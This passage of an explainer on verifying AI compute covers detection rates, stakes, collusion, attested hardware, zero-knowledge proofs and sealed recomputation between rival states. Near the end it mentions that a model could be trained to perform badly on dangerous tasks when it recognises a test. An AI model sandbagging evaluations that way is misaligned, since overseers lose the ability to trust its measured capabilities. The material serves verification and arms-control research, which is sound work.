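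### Was it a fault or a cheat?

Suppose the referee finds that company A reported the wrong output for one multiplication in step 5,127. The client now knows whose file to reject, but not why the output was wrong. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a mismatch could come from an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory or an error in the checking software. A cheat who can blame any mismatch on a malfunction has much less reason to fear detection, but an agreement between states would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating.

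False alarms can easily outnumber real cheats. Suppose 10 of 1,000 providers cheat and an audit catches half of them, while 1.4% of honest providers fail by chance. The audit flags 5 cheats and about 14 honest providers, so only about a quarter of the flagged providers are cheating.

Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what typical false alarms look like. The parties should also agree on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage and ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves open what this procedure should be, but the methods covered so far suggest four stages:

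1. **Repeat.** Company A reruns the disputed step from the last agreed checkpoint on the same machine, with the verifier watching. If the wrong result comes back, a random fault is unlikely. If the right one appears, a random fault is possible, but so is a cheat that behaves while someone is watching.
2. **Change the hardware.** An independent party repeats the step on another machine of the same type, then on a different type. If only A's machine gives the wrong result, the machine is probably defective. If every machine of that type gives it, the specification or the arithmetic probably has a gap.
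3. **Disclose more.** A reveals its software versions, machine logs and neighbouring checkpoints, and the verifier compares them with whatever A committed to earlier. It also checks A's other runs for the same error.
4. **Classify.** The parties compare the evidence with criteria that they agreed on before the run.

All this takes little computing because the referee has already narrowed the dispute to one operation. Repeating step 5,127 ten times takes about 0.1% of the computing used in the original run.

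The kind of disagreement the referee found is also evidence of its cause. A flipped bit can corrupt an output, but it is very unlikely to replace one of the client's letters with a different, well-written one. A wrong graph suggests a software error or a deliberate change, since random faults rarely produce a coherent record of the wrong operation.

| Verdict | Evidence that supports it | What could still mislead |
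|---|---|---|
| Random fault, such as a bit flip | The error disappears on repeating, and one wrong value accounts for all later differences | A cheat can alter one value deliberately |
| Defective machine | The same machine makes errors in unrelated jobs | The company may choose which jobs to show |
| Version or set-up error | An undeclared version reproduces the reported result exactly, and the error affects all runs since an update | The company may have chosen that version to save money |
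| Error by the verifier or in the specification | Independent parties who follow the specification get both results | The parties may not be independent |
| Intent | No plausible fault or version reproduces the result, the change benefits the company, and its records contradict its explanation | An unusual fault that nobody thought to test |

If the arithmetic is repeatable, the verifier can test the bit-flip explanation by flipping the suspected bit in the correct output and continuing the run. If this reproduces all of A's later checkpoints exactly, a single flipped bit explains the whole difference between the files. If it doesn't, something else went wrong too.

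The verifier can test for a version error in a similar way. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for repeatable inference that fixes the library and driver versions and records the type of chip with each result. When a company's records are less complete, the verifier can rerun the disputed operation with the versions the company probably used. If one of those versions reproduces thousands of wrong values bit for bit, it is practically impossible that the match is a coincidence.

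An exact match still doesn't show whether the company used the wrong set-up on purpose. It might have forgotten to update its driver, which gains it nothing, or stored the weights in 8 bits without saying so, which saves money. The error is more likely to be innocent if it appears equally often in jobs where it brings no benefit. If it appears only where the company expected no check, that is strong evidence that it was deliberate.

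New hardware or software can push honest results past a system's tolerance thresholds. Yao and colleagues propose that the committee settle such cases and then update the thresholds for the new setup. The verifier should measure the new thresholds itself, since a dishonest provider gains from looser ones.

Repeated errors are unlikely to be accidental. Suppose earlier tests show that honest machines produce one random error in every 10,000 segments. If a verifier checks 200 segments from each company, about 2% of honest companies will have an error, but only about 0.02% will have two or more. This assumes that errors are independent, but one defective chip could spoil dozens of segments, so the verifier should rule out a bad machine before counting errors.

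Some cases will remain unresolved, despite Cankaya's aim that every investigation should end in a verdict. A company may have wiped the machine or lost the logs, which could be carelessness or a way to hide evidence. The parties can discourage both by agreeing beforehand which records a company must keep and for how long, and that missing records will count against it.

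## How often to check and how much to penalise

An investigation can start only after someone finds a mismatch, but repeating every job to look for mismatches doubles the computation. Most verifiers therefore check a random sample and rely on a penalty to discourage the cheating that the sample would miss. The number of checks they need depends on how much of the work is false, and the size of the penalty depends on how much a cheat could gain.

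Suppose the client now pays a company to write a million letters a year with the fine-tuned model, and can afford to repeat 3,200 of them. The company might use a cheaper model for some letters, or change one sentence in one letter because somebody else is paying it to.

### The chance of catching a false record

If a share f of the records is false, one random check lands on a true record with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, all k of them land on true records with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

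1 − (1 − f)^k

If the company used the cheaper model for 0.1% of the letters, a client making 3,200 checks would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one, because the probability of missing them all is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%. If only one letter in the million is false, the chance of catching it is about 0.3%.

| Share of records that is false | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
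|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| One record in a million | 950,000 |

Except in the last row, the number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by f. The formula does not include the total number of records, so, as Guo and colleagues point out, a service that answers billions of requests a day needs no more checks than a small one if the same share of answers is false.

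The simple formula assumes the verifier may draw the same record twice. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system for proving randomly chosen parts of a language model's computation, gives the exact formula for a verifier that never repeats a draw. The chance of missing every false record is the number of ways to choose the sample from the true records, divided by the number of ways to choose it from all the records. With five checks on ten records, one of them false, the chance of detection is 50%, while the simple formula gives 41%. *TensorCommitments* (2026) includes a proof that the chance of detection without repeats is never lower than the simple formula gives, so a verifier can safely use the simple one.

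If each check recognises only half of the false records it lands on, the verifier needs roughly twice as many checks.

A prover that cheats repeatedly is more likely to be caught than one that cheats once. In the set-up that *Seal, Then Sample* measures, the verifier samples 3 of 161 parts, so each audit has a 1.86% chance of catching a single false part. A prover that needs only one false answer faces that risk once, but a prover that falsifies one part in every run would have a 95% chance of being caught within about 160 independent audits.

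As with false training segments, random checks deter widespread cheating far better than they deter one decisive lie. Even 6,400 checks would catch the single false letter only 0.6% of the time. The client would do better to check every letter in which a lie could be very valuable, such as those that settle large claims, and sample the rest.

### When cheating stops paying

A covert adversary weighs the gain from cheating against the risk of exposure. If d is the chance of detection, L is what the party loses when caught and G is its expected gain, cheating does not pay when

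d × L > G

A party found to have misreported can lose the payment for the job, future business and a stake, which is a deposit held as security against misreporting.

Suppose the cheaper model saves the company $10,000 a year and the client has a 96% chance of noticing. A penalty of about $10,400 is then enough to deter the company. If somebody offers the company $1 million to change one letter, and the client has a 0.32% chance of noticing, the penalty would have to exceed $312 million. Few companies could post such a deposit, so the client can't rely on sampling and penalties to deter that change.

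Repeating one random segment of a training job can be enough to deter a company that only wants to save effort. Suppose the job costs M to carry out and pays R, where R is greater than M. A company that falsifies a share f of the segments saves f × M. The client catches it with probability f and withholds the whole payment, so the company's expected loss is f × R. This is more than it saves, so cheating loses money on average whatever share the company falsifies, even without a stake.

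Zhao and colleagues rely on this reasoning in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. They trained small image classifiers in 1,000 segments, with payment set at twice the cost. Honest training was the most profitable strategy even when each verifier checked only one segment.

More checks are needed if several companies race and only the first to finish gets paid, because skipping work also improves a company's chance of winning. Suppose each extra 1% of honest work lowers that chance by no more than 1%, and a check always detects a false segment. For the same 1,000 segments and payment, 16 checks are then needed without a stake under Zhao and colleagues' formulas, but two are enough if a company caught cheating also forfeits a stake equal to the payment.

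These results don't cover a company that profits from the corrupted model itself, for instance because a rival of the client has paid for a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding anomaly detection for this case but leave the details to future work.

### Proof of Sampling

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, calculate how often to check a network of providers that answer individual requests. Both work for Hyperbolic Labs, a company in this market. Their protocol has four steps:

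1. The network picks a provider at random, and the provider computes the answer.
2. With probability p, the network orders a check. Otherwise it pays the provider and the round ends.
3. If there is a check, the network picks one or more other providers at random, and each computes the answer independently.
4. If all the answers match, everyone gets paid. If they don't, an arbitration procedure decides who was honest. Honest parties get paid and dishonest ones lose their stake.

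The analysis makes several assumptions:

- Honest answers match exactly, and a false answer matches another answer only if the two providers have colluded.
- Every provider would rather do the work and get paid than lose its stake.
- The first provider and its accomplices make up at most a share r of the network.
- Arbitration never penalises an honest party. In Zhang and Wang's design for AI services, a two-thirds vote of the network decides.

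Let C be the cost of computing an answer, R the payment and S the stake. With one checker, honesty is the best strategy for everyone if

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

A provider that makes up an answer saves C. It loses R + S if the answer is checked and the checker is not an accomplice, which happens with probability p(1 − r). Under the formula, the expected loss must exceed the saving. With C = 1, R = 1.2, S = 20 and r = 0.1, p must be greater than 1 / (0.9 × 21.2), or about 5.2%. Zhang and Wang's own example has a stake of 150 and needs checks on only 0.735% of answers.

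Such low rates depend on a further assumption, that an undetected cheat gains nothing beyond the payment. Zhang and Wang also give a general condition that allows for a larger gain. If nobody colludes and an undetected cheat earns U in total, the condition becomes

p > (U + C − R) / (U + S)

If a false answer is worth 1,000 to somebody, the checking rate p has to exceed 999.8 / 1,020, or 98%. To bring that rate back to about 5%, the network would have to raise the stake from 20 to about 18,000.

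Even the 98% figure holds only if a check prevents the gain. Zhang and Wang suggest that users need not wait for the check, because rational providers will already have answered honestly. But if a user acts on a false answer before the check finishes, the cheating provider keeps its gain of 1,000 and loses only its payment and stake. A stake of 20 could not deter it even if the network checked every answer.

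The stake must also cover all the work a provider has in progress. If one stake of 20 backs 1,000 simultaneous requests, a provider can falsify all the results and lose the stake only once.

### The verifier's dilemma

Checking takes effort too, and a checker that expects to find nothing has a reason to skip it. Zhang and Wang show this problem in a rival type of scheme, in which outsiders decide for themselves whether to check. Suppose a check costs 1 and catching a cheat earns a net reward of 100. If fewer than one answer in 101 is false, checking loses money on average, so the outsiders stop and cheating becomes profitable again.

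Providers and outside checkers settle at a point where neither gains by changing its behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 and a stake of 150, providers falsify about 1% of answers and outsiders check about 0.7% of them, so nearly all false answers go undetected. A user who makes 50 requests a day would receive an undetected false answer about every two days. Raising the reward to 1,000 would reduce the share of false answers to about 0.1%.

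This is the verifier's dilemma. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state it as an impossibility theorem with three conditions:

- A checker reports only "pass" or "fail".
- An honest result always passes an honest check.
- An honest check costs something.

Under these conditions, no payment scheme can make it stable for the prover and all the checkers to always be honest. If the prover is always honest, every genuine check ends in "pass", so a checker can report "pass" without doing the work and receive the same payment.

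Verifiers may also do only part of their work. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, verifiers were supposed to check 50 segments of each training run. Even when a substantial share of provers cheated, checking 20 to 30 segments caught most of the cheaters, so a verifier could save money by stopping there.

#### Planted errors

A client can plant errors and pay checkers to find them. If 5% of the records contain a planted error and a check costs 1, a bonus of more than 20 per error makes checking worthwhile even if no prover ever cheats.

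Planting errors is harder in training, because a false segment would spoil everything after it. Zhao and colleagues instead have the prover train some segments, called flags, with a different but valid seed, so the resulting model is as good as any other. The prover commits to the list of flags beforehand. Each flag uses one of two alternative seeds, and the checker has to report which. If it only had to report that a segment was a flag, it could try the ordinary seed, see that the result didn't match, and write "flag" without further work.

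A checker earns a reward for correctly reporting a flag and loses twice that amount for disagreeing with the majority. If a fifth of the segments are flags, the reward has to be more than 11 times the cost of repeating one segment. An honest checker then earns roughly twice what it spends.

A dishonest prover can also use flags to hide a false segment by describing it as a flag. A checker that finds that the ordinary seed doesn't match will try one alternative seed and, if that fails too, assume the other. That assumption agrees with the prover's claim half the time. With five honest checkers and a majority of three, each false segment they check therefore has only a 50% chance of being exposed.

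Checking also takes more work than it first appears. Zhao and colleagues report that verifying 50 of 1,000 segments took each checker 6.1% of the training time, which adds up to about 30% for five checkers.

#### Peer prediction

Somebody still has to judge whether the checkers' reports are right. Peer prediction avoids the need for a judge by paying each checker according to how its report compares with those of others who checked the same record. Suppose a fifth of the records are flags, a check costs 1, and the payments are as follows:

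| | Other checker reports "clean" | Other checker reports "flag" |
|---|---|---|
| Report "clean" | +2 | −10 |
| Report "flag" | −10 | +10 |

If the other checker is honest, an honest checker earns 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 2.6 on average. A lazy checker that always reports "clean" loses 0.4 on average, and one that always reports "flag" loses 6. A checker that looks and then reports the opposite of what it found loses 10 plus the cost of checking.

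The flags are essential because, if every record were clean, two lazy checkers could report "clean" every time and collect 2 each. Zhao, Chen and Zhou combine flags with comparison, and prove that suitable payments exist under fairly mild conditions. Their scheme tolerates checkers that sometimes miss a flag, but it assumes that an honest record never looks dishonest, so it suits bitwise comparison better than comparison within a tolerance.

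Large penalties can make peer prediction fragile. Suppose each checker's payment is averaged over comparisons with all the others, and some of the others lie out of malice. With the payments above, an honest checker that sees a clean record still makes a profit if up to 8% of the others report "flag". If the penalty for disagreement were 50 instead of 10, the same checker would lose money once 2% of them did. Zhao, Chen and Zhou therefore recommend a wide gap between honest and dishonest earnings, with small payments and penalties.

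#### Asking for the output

The simplest way to stop checkers from writing "pass" without doing the work is to ask each one for its full output, or a hash of it, instead of a verdict. A lazy checker can't guess the text of a letter or the weights of a model. Proof of Sampling uses this method, which depends on honest outputs matching and on checkers being unable to get the answer from somebody else.

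### Copying and collusion

To prevent copying, Proof of Sampling hides all answers until every checker has finished, and the providers don't know in advance who will check whom. As with commitments, a provider can still send its answer privately to an accomplice.

Choosing checkers at random makes it less likely that an accomplice does the checking. If accomplices run 10% of a large network, a single checker will be an accomplice 10% of the time, two checkers will both be accomplices 1% of the time, and three will all be accomplices 0.1% of the time. Zhang and Wang argue that partial collusion is unstable because even one honest checker will expose the fraud. The accomplices would therefore do better to report it and collect the reward than to support it and lose their stakes.

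It is hard to know how many providers are accomplices. Anyone can join the network that Zhang and Wang describe, so one company could register many providers under different names. Requiring a stake for each provider makes this expensive but doesn't prevent it. If accomplices ran half of the network in the earlier example and its operators knew this, the minimum rate of checking would rise from 5.2% to 9.4%.

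Planted flags help only while most checkers are honest. In the peer-prediction example, checkers who all agree to report "flag" every time earn 10 each without doing any work. In Zhao and colleagues' training scheme, a majority of checkers overrules the prover's list of flags, so a colluding majority could also take an honest prover's payment.

A prover can collude with checkers too. If one of the five checkers is an accomplice, the chance that they expose a false segment falls from 50% to 31%, and with two accomplices it falls to 12.5%. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the verifiers would have to check 60% more segments in the first case and four times as many in the second.

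*Too Late to Slash* (2026) explains why penalties for planning to collude can fail when applied to validators, the parties that confirm transactions on a blockchain. Validators could join a plot through anonymous accounts, and the system could not tell whether a particular validator or somebody else owned such an account. A penalty might therefore fall on an honest party. This would violate what the paper calls honest-stake safety, the rule that no evidence the system accepts may convict a party that followed the protocol.

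### Penalties when honest parties can fail

Penalising every mismatch breaks that rule if honest machines sometimes disagree. Suppose honest machines disagree by accident in one check out of 10,000. Over 3,200 checks, the chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.9999^3,200, or 27%, so the client can't treat the first mismatch as proof of cheating.

It could wait for more mismatches. Suppose the letters cost the company 1 unit to produce, the contract pays 1.2, and the company loses a stake of 20 if the client penalises it. If errors are independent, the results are:

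| Mismatches that trigger the penalty | Chance of penalising an honest company | Chance of penalising one that falsified 0.1% of letters | Honest company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 97% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 87% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 68% | 0.09 |

An honest company makes a profit of only 0.2 before penalties, so it would refuse the contract unless the client waited for three mismatches before penalising it. But the client would then miss almost a third of the cheats. It is better to investigate after the first mismatch, as in the previous section, and to penalise the company only if the investigation rules out a fault.

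In practice, failures may not be independent. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) models penalties for operational faults and notes that parties may fail together because they share an operator, a piece of software or a cloud provider. One bad update could therefore produce hundreds of mismatches at once and cause many honest companies to lose their stakes.

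Yao and colleagues build false alarms into the deterrence condition. If d is the chance of penalising a cheat and e is the chance of penalising an honest provider for the same job, the penalty has to satisfy

penalty > saving from cheating / (d − e)

The difference matters because a penalty deters cheating only if cheaters are more likely than honest providers to incur it. Suppose cheating saves 0.8 and d is 5%. The penalty must exceed 16 if there are no false alarms, 20 if e is 1%, and 80 if e is 4%. If e reaches 5%, no penalty deters cheating. The payment must also compensate honest providers for the risk of being wrongly penalised, which at these penalties adds 0.2 per job when e is 1% and 3.2 when it is 4%.

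Yao and colleagues fund random checks through a fee on users, and let anyone else challenge a result at their own expense. A successful challenger receives a share of the cheat's stake, while a challenger that disputes an honest result can lose its deposit. Like Zhang and Wang's simple formula, the analysis leaves out gains from outside the job. It assumes that a targeted attack costs more than the job pays, but that cost doesn't deter a provider whom someone else is paying to attack.

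Some schemes make the penalty itself more lenient. In *TRUST*, human auditors vote on a model's reasoning, and an auditor who votes incorrectly loses money with a probability that falls as the auditor's reputation rises. If the probability ranged from 10% to 50%, an auditor with a reputation of 0.9 out of 1 would pay for 14% of mistakes, and one with a reputation of 0.2 would pay for 42%. This protects careful auditors who make occasional errors, but an auditor with an excellent record also risks less by selling one important vote.

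*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a network for running language models in which a provider can appeal by paying a fee. A successful appeal pays back twice the fee, so the provider gains on average if its chance of success is above one half. The scheme is designed so that only honest providers have a chance that high.

This requires more than a bare majority of honest checkers. If an honest output falls outside the tolerance 1% of the time, *VeriLLM*'s formula requires each checker to be honest with probability above 51%. If the rate is 10%, the requirement rises to about 62%.

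### What deployed schemes have shown

Several companies now run AI services backed by stakes. Many use restaking, in which people who have already deposited the cryptocurrency Ether to secure the Ethereum blockchain pledge the same deposit to other services. Confiscating some of a stake as a penalty is called slashing.

*EigenAI* describes two levels of checking. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen members of the network regenerate an answer, but they can't take anyone's stake. If somebody formally disputes an answer, a larger committee regenerates it in secure hardware, and a two-thirds majority can order slashing. The challenger and the committee share the slashed stake. The light audits are meant to maintain a constant risk of inspection at little expense, while the stricter procedure protects honest providers from losing stake because of a single mistaken check.

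The operator says the service is live. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* reports that 10,000 test runs on matching GPUs gave identical outputs and that repeatable arithmetic added about 1.8% to response times. The post gives no figures for challenges, detected cheats or slashed stakes.

Ten thousand matching runs are good evidence that accidental mismatches are rare, but if errors are independent, the result is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 3,200 checks would have a 62% chance of falsely flagging an honest provider at least once. EigenCloud tested only repeatability, so the results also don't show whether the stakes would deter a provider that could profit from cheating.

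Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), researchers outside these companies, studied the incentives in EigenAI, VeriLLM and a third service, Sertn AVS, in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. Such services usually justify their security with a condition for a single round: the stake, multiplied by the share of it that a cheat loses and by the audit rate, must be at least as large as the saving from cheating.

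The condition can fail when a provider works for a long time and loses only part of its stake each time an audit catches it cheating. Suppose cheating saves 1 a day, the chance of an audit is 1% a day, and a provider caught cheating loses 20% of its stake. The condition then requires a stake of 1 / (0.01 × 0.2), or 500. The stake falls to 400 after the provider is caught once and to 320 after it is caught twice. The expected penalty therefore falls from 1 a day to 0.8 and then 0.64, which is less than the 1 a day that cheating saves.

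Shang and colleagues derive how much larger the stake has to be. The required stake is the single-round stake multiplied by

1 + δca / (1 − δ)

where c is the audit rate, a is the share of the stake lost and δ is the chance that the provider's relationship with the service survives another day, adjusted slightly for the cost of tying up money. With δ = 0.95, the stake in the example must rise from 500 to 519. The correction grows as providers stay longer, and at δ = 0.999 the stake has to triple.

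Using parameters from the three services, Shang and colleagues calculate that each passes the single-round test but leaves cheating profitable. At δ = 0.95, a provider could raise its earnings by cheating by 5.4 to 8.2% on EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9% on VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5% on Sertn AVS. Expelling providers after repeated offences hardly changes this, because a cheating provider collects most of its gains before it is expelled.

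These figures come from a model, not from observed cheating. Shang and colleagues estimate the provider's saving from the difference in market price between the promised model and a cheaper one, which may differ from the actual saving. Their values of δ are also questionable, because they use 0.92 to 0.98 while the daily exit rates and capital costs they report imply about 0.985 to 0.995. In the example above, the implied values would raise the extra stake from 4% to between 13% and 40%, so the problem may be larger than they suggest.

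They directly measured how well audits can detect a substituted model, using nine pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The signal was stronger when the substitute was much cheaper than the promised model, so the substitutions that save the most money are the easiest to detect, which helps against cost-cutting.

Shang and colleagues propose auditing providers more often after suspicious results, taking more from those with poor records and releasing stakes gradually. In simulations, this reduced the profit from cheating by 31 to 54%. Taking the whole stake at the first offence would eliminate the remaining profit, but one false alarm could then ruin an honest provider. A penalised provider could instead lose part of its stake and have to restore it before taking on more work, so that it has as much to lose as before.

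## Checks between rivals who keep secrets and share no court

A client can require a company to post a deposit that it loses if it cheats, but a state is unlikely to let a rival hold a deposit large enough to deter cheating. Suppose two rival states agree not to deploy a new AI model until it has passed certain tests, and not to train models above a certain size. If one state breaks the agreement, no court can seize anything from it, and the other state's main recourse is to stop complying too.

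The verifier also can't see most of what the earlier checks need. Repeating a segment of training requires the weights and the data, which a rival could use to build the same model. An evaluator may also be unwilling to show its test questions, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to pass.

Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government secretly breaking the rules with all its domestic companies, and the verifier is a similar alliance that hopes to steal weights and code during the inspection. If the prover can get only a little data past the monitors, it can't do much undeclared work on the machines, so a small leak of this kind is tolerable. But when the verifier's equipment handles the prover's weights and customer data, even a few leaked bits could matter.

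The states could reveal less by checking only totals, such as the amount of computation that went into a training run. Cankaya objects that totals wouldn't show whether a state ran an approved model, or whether it used the model for something the agreement bans, such as a covert influence campaign. Checking compliance with rules like these takes evidence about individual pieces of work.

### Attested hardware

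Some chips can sign a statement about the program they are running. The manufacturer stores a private key inside the chip, and the job runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that even the machine's owner can't inspect. The chip hashes the code and weights and signs the hash with its key. A verifier who checks the signature learns that a genuine chip ran files with that hash, but not what the files contain.

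Nobody has to repeat the job, so the check takes little computing, but both states have to trust everyone who designed, made and handled the chip. A prover that extracts the chip's signing key can sign any statement. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that NVIDIA hadn't designed its version to withstand advanced physical attacks.

The manufacturer could also have planted a weakness. Cankaya cites researchers who built a backdoor by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The change adds no components and leaves the layout the same, so the backdoor is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two nuclear rivals could both trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

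Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more optimistic. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, they propose a separate security processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. States could develop the design together and justify every choice to each other. If they don't trust a joint design, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless the processors' outputs matched.

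An international body would oversee production and might take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. With ten compromised devices, the chance would be only 1%. This is a weakness because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model.

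### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than trust in the chip, to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For example, a developer could prove that a committed set of weights turns a given prompt into a given answer without revealing anything else about them.

The difficulty is the amount of computing. Cankaya and Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, give costs for several proof systems:

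| Proof system | What it proved | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One answer from a model with 81 million parameters | About an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory |
| zkLLM | One pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 GPU |
| VeriLoRA | One step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds on an A100 |

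This overhead may be acceptable for checking a random sample of answers. Cankaya imagines a service with 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. If it set aside 100 GPUs for proofs at zkLLM's speed, it could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed in a day, a verifier using the detection formula from the previous section could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. That limit would still allow almost 5 million forbidden requests a day.

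The calculation uses a 13-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading models. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much computation per proof, but that estimate extrapolates a trend well beyond the model sizes that zkLLM's developers measured.

The proof systems in the table also replace the GPU's floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU ran. They would be far too slow for a full training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times the training itself.

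Their own 2026 blueprint aims to bring this below 10%. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the model's architecture, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of values in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes them. A device belonging to the auditor hashes the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
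3. The auditor chooses a step and some random entries from the calculations in it. The developer reruns the step on its own GPUs and passes the results to a program that produces the proof.
4. The program confirms that these results match the published roots. It then repeats the arithmetic for the chosen entries only, rounding as the GPU does.

Most of the saving comes from the last step. If at least 1% of the entries are false, checking 4,605 of them will miss the problem about once in 10²⁰ tries. But like other random checks, this one would probably miss a small, deliberate change. If only one entry in a million is false, the chance of finding one is less than 0.5%.

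Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the verification system would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Nobody has built the system or measured its overhead at that scale. Most of the estimated increase is the cost of making the arithmetic repeatable, a figure that comes from a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. That figure doesn't cover runs that split each layer among several GPUs. The existing settings for making those runs repeatable cut the bandwidth between GPUs by 64 to 89%, so someone would have to write a new kernel.

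The blueprint doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. Since most leading models depend on the first two, it can't verify a typical frontier model from start to finish. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think support for all three can be added without redesigning the system, and expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months.

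They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of training for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has done this, presumably meaning in the GPU's own arithmetic, since they also credit VeriLoRA with proving backward passes in fixed-point numbers. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to rethink the whole protocol.

### Recomputing a sample in a sealed facility

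Cankaya prefers to have computers repeat the work inside the prover's own data centre, in a sealed environment that neither state controls alone. Each state brings a computer it trusts, and nothing leaves the environment unless the computers agree. Cankaya would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became fast enough.

The design divides the data centre into groups of machines, perhaps a few hundred AI chips each, and allows each group only one monitored link to the outside. Suppose a user sends a prompt to a model in one of these groups. Here is what happens to the record of it:

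1. **Tap.** A splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, copies the light on the link to a network tap. The copy contains the prompt, the answer and all the other traffic on the link.
2. **Hash.** The tap hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets, without working out where one file ends and the next begins. It sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. **Cross-check.** The prover gets a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes to make sure they contain no stolen data. The signal also passes through a device that converts it from light to electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. The verifier gets a copy of the result, so it would notice if the prover had changed a hash.
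4. **Storage.** The prover keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.
5. **Challenge.** Days or months later, the verifier picks hashes at random, including the ones for this prompt. The request enters the sealed environment through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction.
6. **Recomputation.** The prover supplies the matching traffic and the details that determine rounding. At least three computers, one each from the prover, the verifier and a third party, check the traffic against the hashes. Each then recomputes the model's answer and screens it against the agreement's rules.
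7. **Disclosure.** If the three verdicts match, the verifier receives the result in an agreed format. This might be just the hashes that passed, or the hashes of any suspicious material. It never receives the prompt, the answer or the weights.

The recomputation may need fast GPUs, which neither state can fully trust. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer give the GPU the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer. Without that answer, a compromised GPU has to do the calculation to produce a match.

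If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the recomputed answer differs, the parties investigate whether the cause was a fault or cheating. If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the facility and the parties investigate why. A dishonest verifier could exploit this by making its computer fail on purpose, since whether a result appears conveys one bit of information. The parties therefore have to agree on how many failures they will tolerate.

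Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. Stock exchanges already use network taps, but nobody has built a version of this system that rival states could trust. Cankaya presents the proposal as a working draft and doesn't yet know how to power and install the equipment securely. It's also unclear whether the prover could account for all the traffic on the link, much of which has nothing to do with running models. Monitoring training would be harder, because the taps would have to enclose a much larger group of machines or handle far more data.

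| Method | Why the verifier believes the result | Cost | What the states have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | A chip signed a hash of the code and weights | Little computing, but strong security may need new chips | Everyone who designed, made or handled the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The proof is mathematically sound | 803 GPU-seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model; an estimated 2 to 10% for training, in a system not yet built | The public proof program and whoever recorded the evidence |
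| Sealed recomputation | Computers from both sides reached the same verdict | No measured figure; the target is under 10% of the hardware's cost | Each state's own computer, the optical parts and the guards |

Better proofs wouldn't replace the taps, because without the taps a prover could give a valid proof about an invented record. If states needed a system within a few years, sealed recomputation would be the most realistic of the three, because it uses existing chips and mostly familiar parts. But they would have to accept a rival's equipment inside their data centres.

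### Was the evaluation authentic?

The two states in the example also agreed to test models before deploying them. If one state reports that its model passed, the other needs to know that the first state tested the model it uses and that the test could have found a problem.

As Scher and Thiergart propose, attested hardware can show that the evaluated model is the deployed one if the signed hashes from evaluation and deployment match. A verifier could also repeat the last part of the training run and check that it produces the evaluated weights. The test would run in a trusted execution environment that accepts only code both sides have approved, so the developer wouldn't see the questions and the evaluator wouldn't see the weights.

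Requiring identical hashes may be too strict, because developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart propose a secure record of every change, like the version histories programmers keep. The verifier could then confirm that the released model differs from the tested one only by a limited number of changes. If the model is available to the public, the verifier can also repeat some tests after release and compare the results.

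Where the chips aren't secure enough, inspectors could watch the evaluation or repeat part of it in a data centre that both states trust. This requires less new technology but exposes more secrets.

None of these methods shows that the test accurately measured the model's abilities. A developer could train a model to perform badly on dangerous tasks when it recognises a test, and the hashes would still match. Scher and Thiergart doubt that evaluators could rule this out for very advanced models. They suggest that intelligence agencies also look for signs that a state is using far more capable models than the ones it submits, although such signs would be hard to find if the state used the stronger models only for AI research or hacking.

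### When staying in the agreement pays

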